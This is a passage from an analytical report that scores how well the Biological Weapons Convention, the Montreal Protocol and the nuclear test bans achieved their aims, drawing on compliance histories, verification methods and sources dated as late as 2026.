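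The UN inspectors who arrived in Iraq in 1991 had much stronger powers than anything in the later draft protocol. They could demand records and enter any site, and sanctions would stay in place until Iraq satisfied them. Even so, Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had had an offensive program. By then the inspectors had found purchases that no civilian use could explain. Iraq did not admit to filling weapons until that August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former head of military industry, defected. The inspectors supervised the destruction of the main production plant in 1996.

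Both sides of the argument over the protocol can cite the Iraqi case. Inspectors with such powers took four years to get an admission from a defeated country, so occasional visits to declared sites would probably have missed much in the Soviet Union. But the inspectors were getting close to the truth before Kamel defected, and the false declarations gave them specific claims to disprove.

Without inspectors, governments also mistakenly accuse others of violations. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the claim that it had revived its biological weapons program, but the teams that searched the country afterward found no biological weapons.

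### The accusations today

In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the State Department judges that Russia still has an offensive program and is violating Articles I and II. It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program. The public evidence includes renovations at a military institute that once worked on weapons, closed military sites, and annual declarations that omit those sites. This is stronger evidence of secrecy than of a weapons program, and any stronger evidence of a program is classified. The United States and Russia held no talks on the subject in 2024.

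The department also finds North Korea in violation. It is less definite about China and Iran, whose activities "raise concerns." A count of violators could therefore be two or four, depending on whether it includes suspected ones.

Russia accuses the United States and Ukraine in turn. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Russia's Defense Ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The convention permits research on dangerous germs and encourages countries to help one another with it, so paying for a laboratory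 that does this research is not a violation. The accusation needs evidence of a weapons purpose, and *JAV finansuoja laboratorijas Ukrainoje, tačiau „biologinio ginklo“ teorijoms įrodymų nėra*, a fact-check by the Lithuanian outlet 15min, found none.

In October 2026, the United States warned Russia that withholding details about the death of a worker from a plague research center in Siberia ran counter to its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The warning concerned public health rather than weapons, and the death does not prove that a weapons program exists. Still, as with Sverdlovsk, other governments had to ask Moscow for information they could not collect themselves.

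### The talks in 2026

A working group of the parties has been trying since 2022 to agree on ways to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the group will report to a review conference in 2027.

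That percentage may overstate how close a deal is. The group works by consensus, and its agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran have raised most of the recent objections, while the United States has questioned language about legally binding verification. Export restrictions remain "deeply contested," according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

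Even a successful session would not produce inspectors. The draft would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and would leave verification to a further working group. In August, delegates were still negotiating what that group could discuss. An Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 review conference warned them that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

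### Did it fail?

The case for calling the convention a failure is that the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, built more biological weapons than any other country ever had. Other parties could not prove the breach for years, until defectors and a change of regime exposed it. The United States believes that part of the program survives.

Those who call the convention a success focus on countries other than its violators. Guthrie argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also rank the ban among the most successful arms-control agreements, because they define success as restrained behavior, even if there are some violators. No government openly claims a right to these weapons, and there has been no confirmed large-scale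 use in war since 1945. The best-known attack of recent decades, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender worked in the US Army's biodefense laboratory.

The absence of confirmed large-scale use of biological weapons in the fifty years since the convention is weaker evidence of its success than it looks. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, but there was no confirmed large-scale use between 1945 and 1972 either, even though several countries had programs and no treaty banned those programs. The Geneva Protocol, nuclear deterrence and the weapons' own drawbacks were already discouraging use.

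The record on possession has a similar problem. Britain and the United States gave up their biological weapons before the convention existed. If most generals thought the weapons too slow and unreliable, most countries would have done without them anyway, and the convention recorded a decision that governments had already made. European governments similarly promised cuts in sulfur emissions that they expected to make regardless.

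Military uselessness can't fully explain why countries abstained from biological weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, pursued them too. Nixon's advisers had feared that a cheap weapon would appeal to countries with fewer alternatives. Some of the countries that abstained probably had at least a weak interest in the weapons, and an international ban could have been enough to dissuade them. The ban also made it harder for a later American president to reverse Nixon's order, since he would have had to withdraw from a treaty or break it in secret.

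The convention pushed the Soviet program further into secrecy without reducing it, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, along with the Western belief that Moscow was complying. The convention therefore did little or nothing to restrain its most dangerous member and may have been counterproductive, though this evidence does not show that the Soviet program would have been smaller without a treaty.

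### Restraint in general, or no programs at all

How much the Soviet program should count depends on what the convention was for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries would have had programs without the convention and 8 had them with it. The convention then prevented 60 percent of programs. But if one of the 8 employed 60,000 people either way and every other program employed 1,000, total employment fell only from 79,000 to 67,000, or by 15 percent. The 60 percent figure would matter more to someone worried about regional wars and about weapons leaking from many small programs, and the 15 percent figure would matter more to someone worried about a single catastrophic attack.

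The convention's preamble states the stricter aim, a determination "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. A single large program defeats that aim, no matter how many other countries abstain. Diplomats often write preambles that are more ambitious than what they expect governments to do, and Western officials knew in 1972 that they could not check Soviet compliance. They may privately have hoped only for general restraint. But almost no treaty would count as a failure if analysts judged each one against what it later achieved instead of its stated aim.

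### The score for the convention

1. Adoption: yes. All the major military powers joined, though France and China waited until 1984. A few countries of concern stayed outside: Israel never signed, and at the end of 2024 Egypt and Syria had signed without ratifying.
2. Compliance: no. The Soviet Union violated the convention from the start and on an enormous scale, and South Africa also broke it. Most other parties appear to have complied, but nobody has been in a position to check.
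3. Changed behavior: probably, to a modest degree. The convention made it harder to return to these weapons and may have kept some undecided governments away from them. The largest renunciations came before it, and the Soviet Union mainly changed how it hid its work.
4. Aim achieved: no, on the aim in the preamble. On the looser aim of keeping biological weapons rare, yes, with the convention deserving an uncertain share of the credit. A forecaster can use either answer in a base rate, but should choose the aim before looking at the result and apply the same standard to the other cases.

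## The Montreal Protocol, a phase-out backed by trade measures and money

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer penalizes non-members by limiting trade with them and pays poorer countries to comply. Scientists can also monitor compliance remotely by measuring the banned chemicals in the air.

### The problem

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a replacement for the toxic or flammable gases in early refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. CFCs are stable enough to last for decades in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this gives them time to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy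 many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reach the ground.

A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, which gives each government a reason to let others do the cutting.

### A weak treaty that governments kept tightening

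Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework agreement that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had yet established the cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

The first version would not have saved the ozone layer. It required a 50 percent cut in five CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on three halons, the related chemicals in fire extinguishers. At that rate chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. Later agreements did most of the work:

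| Year | Place | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Halve CFC production and consumption by 1998 |
| 1990 | London | End CFCs by 2000; create a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996; add HCFCs, the milder chemicals that were replacing them |
| 2007 | Montreal | Bring the end of HCFCs forward by ten years |
| 2016 | Kigali | Cut HFCs, which replaced both and warm the climate |

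These dates apply to rich countries. Developing countries got about ten more years to make the early cuts and had to end CFC use by 2010.

Delegates in 1987 had to agree only on a modest start and a way to revise it, and two design choices made the later tightening easier. First, the parties can speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers by an "adjustment," which binds all of them without another round of ratification. Only new chemicals require a formal amendment. Second, the protocol requires standing panels of experts to review the evidence at least every four years. One panel assesses the science, and another, whose members include engineers from the industries concerned, assesses which substitutes work and what they cost. At the parties' July 2026 meeting, this technology panel was still briefing delegates on the practical side of ending HCFCs and cutting HFCs, according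 to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### How trade limits changed the choice

The protocol required its parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these limits were central to getting every country to join, because they made joining in each country's own interest.

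A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Ten identical countries are deciding whether to join. Joining means cutting CFCs, which costs a country 3 points and gives all ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1 point each. If the treaty limits trade between members and outsiders, each member loses half a point for every outsider, and each outsider loses half a point for every member. The table gives one country's payoff, depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

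| Others who have joined | No trade limits: join | No trade limits: stay out | Trade limits: join | Trade limits: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

Without trade limits, each of the ten countries always does 2 points better by staying out, so none joins and all get 0, even though each would get 7 if all joined. With the limits, joining becomes the better choice once seven of the other nine have joined. If all nine have, the last country gets 7 by joining and 4.5 by staying out.

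Trade limits also hurt the first countries to join, which lose trade with nearly everyone. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does, and the problem is getting from the second to the first. The negotiators therefore provided that the protocol would bind no one until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. No government risked being the only one bound, and by the time the trade limits started, membership was already close to the level at which other countries would want to join.

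Barrett thought the protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible, although such threats are often empty because carrying them out hurts the country that made them. If CFC production moved to countries outside the treaty, members would lose the business and the environmental benefit, so they had their own reasons to keep out CFCs made there. The protocol also exempted any non-member that could show it was making the same cuts, which made the trade restrictions easier to defend as environmental policy rather than protectionism.

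The historical record is consistent with Barrett's account but doesn't isolate the effect of the trade limits. The protocol entered into force on schedule in January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. But China and India, the two countries whose absence would have mattered most in the long run, did not join until rich countries promised money. Trade limits alone might eventually have brought them in, though with a good deal of resentment.

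### Paying for compliance

The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed on in London in 1990, pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by switching to substitutes. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

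Money also helped with countries that fell behind. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. The parties limited some of its exports, although they could have suspended its rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other members. Donors later paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late.

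The fund's future looks less secure. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, between 41 and 57 percent of the estimate, and $335 million of that was unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, called the $695 million adequate.

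### Results

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The ozone layer itself recovers much more slowly, because old CFCs persist in the air and keep leaking from discarded refrigerators and foam. On current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full. The complete version of its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.)

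A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. That hole covered 25 million square kilometers on average, and would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The level of these chemicals is a better measure of the trend. Since 2000, it has fallen in the Antarctic stratosphere about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

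### The world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists have also modeled what would have happened had nobody restricted these chemicals. In the best-known study, published in 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation more than doubled at northern middle latitudes in summer. In a 2015 study of a shorter period, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues found that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013.

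The physics in these models is well established, but their assumption about human behavior is weaker. Production growing at 3 percent a year increases tenfold in 78 years, and governments would have had to do nothing for decades while skin cancer soared. The models assume no restraint at all, but some was likely even without a treaty, so their results are an upper limit on the treaty's effect.

The estimate of a larger Antarctic hole by 2013 is safer than the longer-term estimate that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone. By 2013, production would have had less time to grow and governments less time to react.

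### The CFC-11 breach

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was making CFC-11 again. This gas was once common in insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. After 2012 its concentration in the air fell only about half as fast as before. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, roughly a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and other measurements in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

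The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen of them admitted using CFC-11, and some said it was cheaper and made better foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, to show that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because few other industrial regions have stations close enough to detect their emissions.

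The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tons a year below their average for 2014 to 2018, roughly where they had been before the rise. Because the breach was fairly short, any delay to the ozone layer's recovery should be small.

A count based on official reports would have shown nearly perfect compliance throughout. Scientists exposed the breach because they could measure the gas from abroad without asking permission. Outsiders could not monitor Soviet germ laboratories this way, and they needed fifteen years to settle what had happened at Sverdlovsk. The first published evidence of the extra CFC-11 emissions appeared about five years after they began, and a published map of the main source followed a little over a year later.

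This success depended partly on the properties of CFC-11, which lasts for about half a century and has no natural source, so even a small amount of illegal production leaves a trace worldwide. It also depended on monitoring stations that scientists had built in the right places for other reasons, and which the treaty does not require anyone to run.

WMO has warned that the ability to track the long-term recovery of the ozone layer is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The parties have discussed for several years filling the gaps in the monitoring network, as EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* notes. They again failed to agree at Kigali in November 2026, this time over matters such as the terms for countries that would host new stations.

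The parties face a similar discrepancy over HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes from factories making other refrigerants. Scientists find much more of it in the air than countries report. At the November meeting, the parties asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

### What the treaty leaves out

The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals such as plastics. Its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent of this material would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent of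 the material escapes. Together these figures imply that emissions are about 19 times as high as they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent escaped.

According to the study, these emissions could, at current rates, delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. This is later than the recovery expected by 2040 outside the polar regions, probably because the 2073 date refers to when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere return to their 1980 level. Ozone can recover sooner because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

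None of this is a breach, since the factories are doing what the treaty allows.

The phase-out also created a new problem, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but trap a great deal of heat. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent, with deadlines from 2036 for rich countries to 2047 for the last group of developing ones.

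So far the amendment is doing well. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that the cuts will prevent more than 80 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with a future in which HFC emissions almost triple.

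The Kigali Amendment has its own limits on trade with countries that have not joined, but these start only in 2033, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Most governments therefore joined years before they could lose any trade by staying out. They may have been looking ahead to 2033, or may have found the treaty attractive enough without the threat because it already worked, funding was available and substitutes were on sale.

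### Would the producers have cut anyway?

Skeptics argue that the protocol mostly recorded what its leading members would have done anyway, as the sulfur agreement in Europe did. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. In 1988 the EPA estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost, so a government that believed these figures had enough reason to make the cuts without a treaty.

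Industry also had reasons to accept the phase-out. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was well placed to sell the replacements, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions in the late 1980s by much more than the protocol required. They concluded that the treaty may have been largely symbolic, formalizing cuts that countries were prepared to make voluntarily.

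This argument is strong for the United States and for the first few years, but much weaker for the world as a whole, where the trend before 1987 counts against it. The early bans on spray cans did reduce world production of the two main CFCs, but other uses kept growing, and by 1987 production had roughly regained its 1974 peak. Britain and France, whose chemical companies had a large share of the export market, resisted deep cuts during the negotiations. The cuts that Murdoch and Sandler measured came mostly after governments had begun negotiating a treaty, so companies may have been preparing to comply with it, which would look the same as voluntary action in such data.

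The prospect of regulation created much of the market for CFC substitutes, which made the switch look easy afterward. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the late 1970s and wound down the work around 1980, when regulation began to seem unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years, given the right incentives. The alternatives cost more than CFCs, so no company could sell many of them until governments restricted CFCs.

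The skeptics' argument is weakest for developing countries. Suppose that rich countries used 85 of every 100 tons of CFCs in 1986 and would have cut their use by 80 percent without a treaty. Suppose also that, with no treaty and no fund, use in developing countries grew by 7 percent a year as people bought refrigerators. After thirty years, rich countries would use 17 tons and developing countries 114, for a total of 131. The growth figures are invented, but they show why even generous assumptions about voluntary cuts by the main producers don't imply that the ozone layer would recover.

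Later events offer some evidence of how manufacturers behave without a binding limit. Some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 in the 2010s, long after substitutes were on the market, when they thought they would not be caught. Feedstock use, which the treaty exempts, more than doubled, and HFC use grew rapidly until governments agreed to limit it. These cases differ from a world without the protocol, since the feedstock exemption, for example, applies to uses in which little of the chemical was supposed to escape. Still, they all count against the idea that ozone-depleting chemicals were disappearing regardless of what governments did.

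Without the protocol, the most plausible outcome lies between the voluntary phase-out that skeptics describe and the steady growth that modelers assume. Rich countries would probably have cut their emissions a good deal, but later and less completely than they did. Total emissions would probably have kept rising for decades, until the damage became alarming enough to force a response.

### The score for the protocol

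1. Adoption: yes. Every country in the United Nations joined, and the parties strengthened the restriction repeatedly after it took effect. The trade limits and the fund both helped, in proportions that nobody can measure.
2. Compliance: mostly. Nearly all parties met nearly all deadlines. Russia was several years late, and factories in China broke the ban on CFC-11 on a large scale until outside scientists found them.
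3. Changed behavior: yes, substantially. The United States and a few others would have made large cuts on their own, but production had been growing before the treaty, and developing countries had little reason to pay for expensive substitutes by themselves. The models that assume 3 percent growth forever overstate the effect.
4. Aim achieved: largely. The preamble names protection of the ozone layer as the purpose and the elimination of ozone-depleting emissions as the ultimate objective. The ozone layer is recovering and should be back to its 1980 state around the middle of the century in most places. Emissions have not ended, because of feedstocks and old equipment. Unlike the recombinant-DNA pause, this restriction faced a hazard that was real and growing, so the good outcome is evidence that it worked.

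## Nuclear test bans, partial and complete

Nuclear test bans had several aims, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which had one. President Kennedy told Americans that the 1963 test ban could reduce radioactive fallout, help limit the arms race and help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Governments have come much closer to the first aim than to the other two, so a forecaster can count the same case as a success or a failure depending on which aim they use.

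There were four main steps: an informal moratorium in 1958, a treaty in 1963 that left only underground tests legal, a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974, and a complete ban in 1996 that has never entered into force. Eight countries have carried out 2,056 tests by a widely used tally. (Other tallies differ slightly, mainly in how they treat devices fired together.)

| Years | US | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Others | Total |
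|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–58, before the moratorium | 194 | 83 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 298 |
| 1959–60, during the moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961–63, collapse of the moratorium to the partial ban | 153 | 138 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 299 |
| 1964–73, after the partial ban | 389 | 174 | 3 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 626 |
| 1974–96, threshold treaty to the complete ban | 294 | 320 | 19 | 156 | 30 | 1 | 820 |
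| 1997–2026, after the complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

### The moratorium of 1958

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. Under public pressure, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a ban in Geneva. The three countries had no signed agreement to stop and no system of verification, and each remained free to resume testing.

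The pause lasted 34 months. The United States announced at the end of 1959 that it no longer considered itself bound by the pause, but it did not resume testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, after preparing in secret. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons (the equivalent of 50 million tons of TNT). The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the next April.

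The moratorium probably didn't reduce the number of tests. The three governments hurried to test before it began, with 116 explosions in 1958 compared with 55 in 1957, and compensated for the pause afterward, with 177 in 1962. From 1958 to 1962 they averaged 72 tests a year, including the two years with none. Some of this growth would have happened anyway because the programs were expanding. Still, the pause looks like a complete success if 1959 is compared only with 1958, while its effect is hard to detect over all five years.

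### The partial ban of 1963

The Geneva negotiators wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to check underground ones. Small underground explosions looked much like earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so American officials insisted on inspecting suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Atmospheric tests could be detected without inspections because their debris drifts across borders and other governments can collect it from aircraft.

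That summer the three governments excluded underground tests from the ban and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963 and bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China refused to sign. The next table counts tests by location, and "above ground" covers all three prohibited environments.

| Country | Above ground, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Above ground, after 1963 | Underground, after 1963 |
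|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out 455 above-ground tests before it and have carried out none since. But they tested more often after the treaty, averaging 57 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1973, compared with 36 tests of all types a year from 1951 to 1958.

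The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric testing fell 95 percent, from a peak of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to about 0.005 by 2000. (Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.) Much of the drop came from radioactive decay and from particles settling out of the air, which would have happened whenever testing stopped. The treaty contributed because its parties stopped adding more fallout. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but their explosions after the treaty made up only about 7 percent of the total explosive power of all atmospheric tests.

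The superpowers might have moved their tests underground even without the treaty. Public anger was growing, and neither had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since the end of 1962. But that pause might have been temporary, since they had just finished the most intense series of tests in history and gaps between series were normal. France and China eventually moved underground without joining the treaty, and France did so after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. Public and diplomatic pressure could therefore work on countries outside the treaty, although the treaty had made atmospheric testing harder to defend.

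Compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty was good except for leaks from some underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each accused the other of letting radioactive debris cross a border, which the treaty forbids.

### The threshold treaty of 1974

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied only from March 1976, so both countries had time for more large tests. It ended underground explosions as large as the American test of about 5 megatons in 1971, but weapons designers could do most of their work below 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union carried out 233 tests in the ten years from 1976, compared with 174 from 1964 to 1973.

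The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stuck in the US Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from the arms-control website Arms Control Wonk. American analysts had estimated the power of Soviet tests partly from experience in Nevada. The hard rock under the main Soviet site carries seismic waves better, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there, and some of the tests that looked too large were probably legal. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, although both governments had promised to observe its limit on the size of tests long before.

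### How the monitoring system works

The 1996 treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 337 facilities, most of which already operate. They use four main types of sensor:

- Seismic stations record waves in the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake comes from blocks of rock sliding past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compression waves relative to the slower waves that travel along the surface.
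- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it can travel thousands of kilometers.
- Infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and about half of them are also meant to collect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks after an underground test. Analysts use weather data to trace it back to its source.

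Seismic data arrive first and locate an explosion, but only radioactive material can show that it was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. Seismic stations detected it within minutes, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up xenon consistent with the test.

Smaller tests are harder to distinguish from earthquakes because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Roughly 13,000 a year fall between magnitudes 4.0 and 4.9, and 130,000 between 3.0 and 3.9. A country trying to cheat can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which analysts call decoupling. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity, this weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold.

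Negotiators in 1958 lacked the stations and methods to distinguish small tests from earthquakes. A group of government scientists began designing a worldwide seismic network in 1976 and ran large trials in the 1980s and 1990s, and the negotiators of the complete ban could build on that work. A complete ban also required governments that were willing to stop testing. Weapons laboratories wanted new designs, and the Reagan administration maintained that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in August 1985 but resumed in February 1987, after the United States had declined to join it.

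Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the monitoring system has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because a test too small to detect would not appear among the known failures, and the system has had only a few known tests to catch.

### A treaty that is not in force

Most of the countries that tested regularly had stopped before the complete ban existed. The last Soviet test was in 1990, the last British one in 1991 and the last American one in 1992, when Congress imposed a pause that President Clinton later extended. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. During the talks, China and France announced that they needed a final round of tests (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). France broke its pause with six tests, the last in January 1996, and China finished that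 July.

India blocked agreement at the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, whereas the Montreal Protocol could take effect without full membership. Eight of the 44 have never ratified the treaty. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed it but did not ratify, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. A ninth country, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. It remains a signatory.

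Even so, testing has nearly stopped. The world averaged about 40 tests a year between the first in 1945 and China's last in 1996. In the thirty years since, there have been ten: two each by India and Pakistan in May 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

Several things probably explain this restraint. Signatories have a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, and the monitoring system makes a sizable secret test very risky. The established nuclear powers also have little need to test, since they have old data, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. This applies especially to the United States, which has conducted 1,030 tests. Experts told Defense News that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey, 2025). Each country's restraint therefore depends heavily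 on the others'.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate. It can't have caused the earlier Soviet, British and American halts, though the negotiations and the treaty gave those governments a reason not to resume testing. It more plausibly influenced the timing of the French and Chinese halts, since both countries completed their last tests before it opened for signature. It may also have hastened India's 1998 tests, because Indian leaders feared that growing pressure to join would end their option to test. The prospect of a pause had similarly led to a rush of tests in 1958.

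### Accusations since 2025

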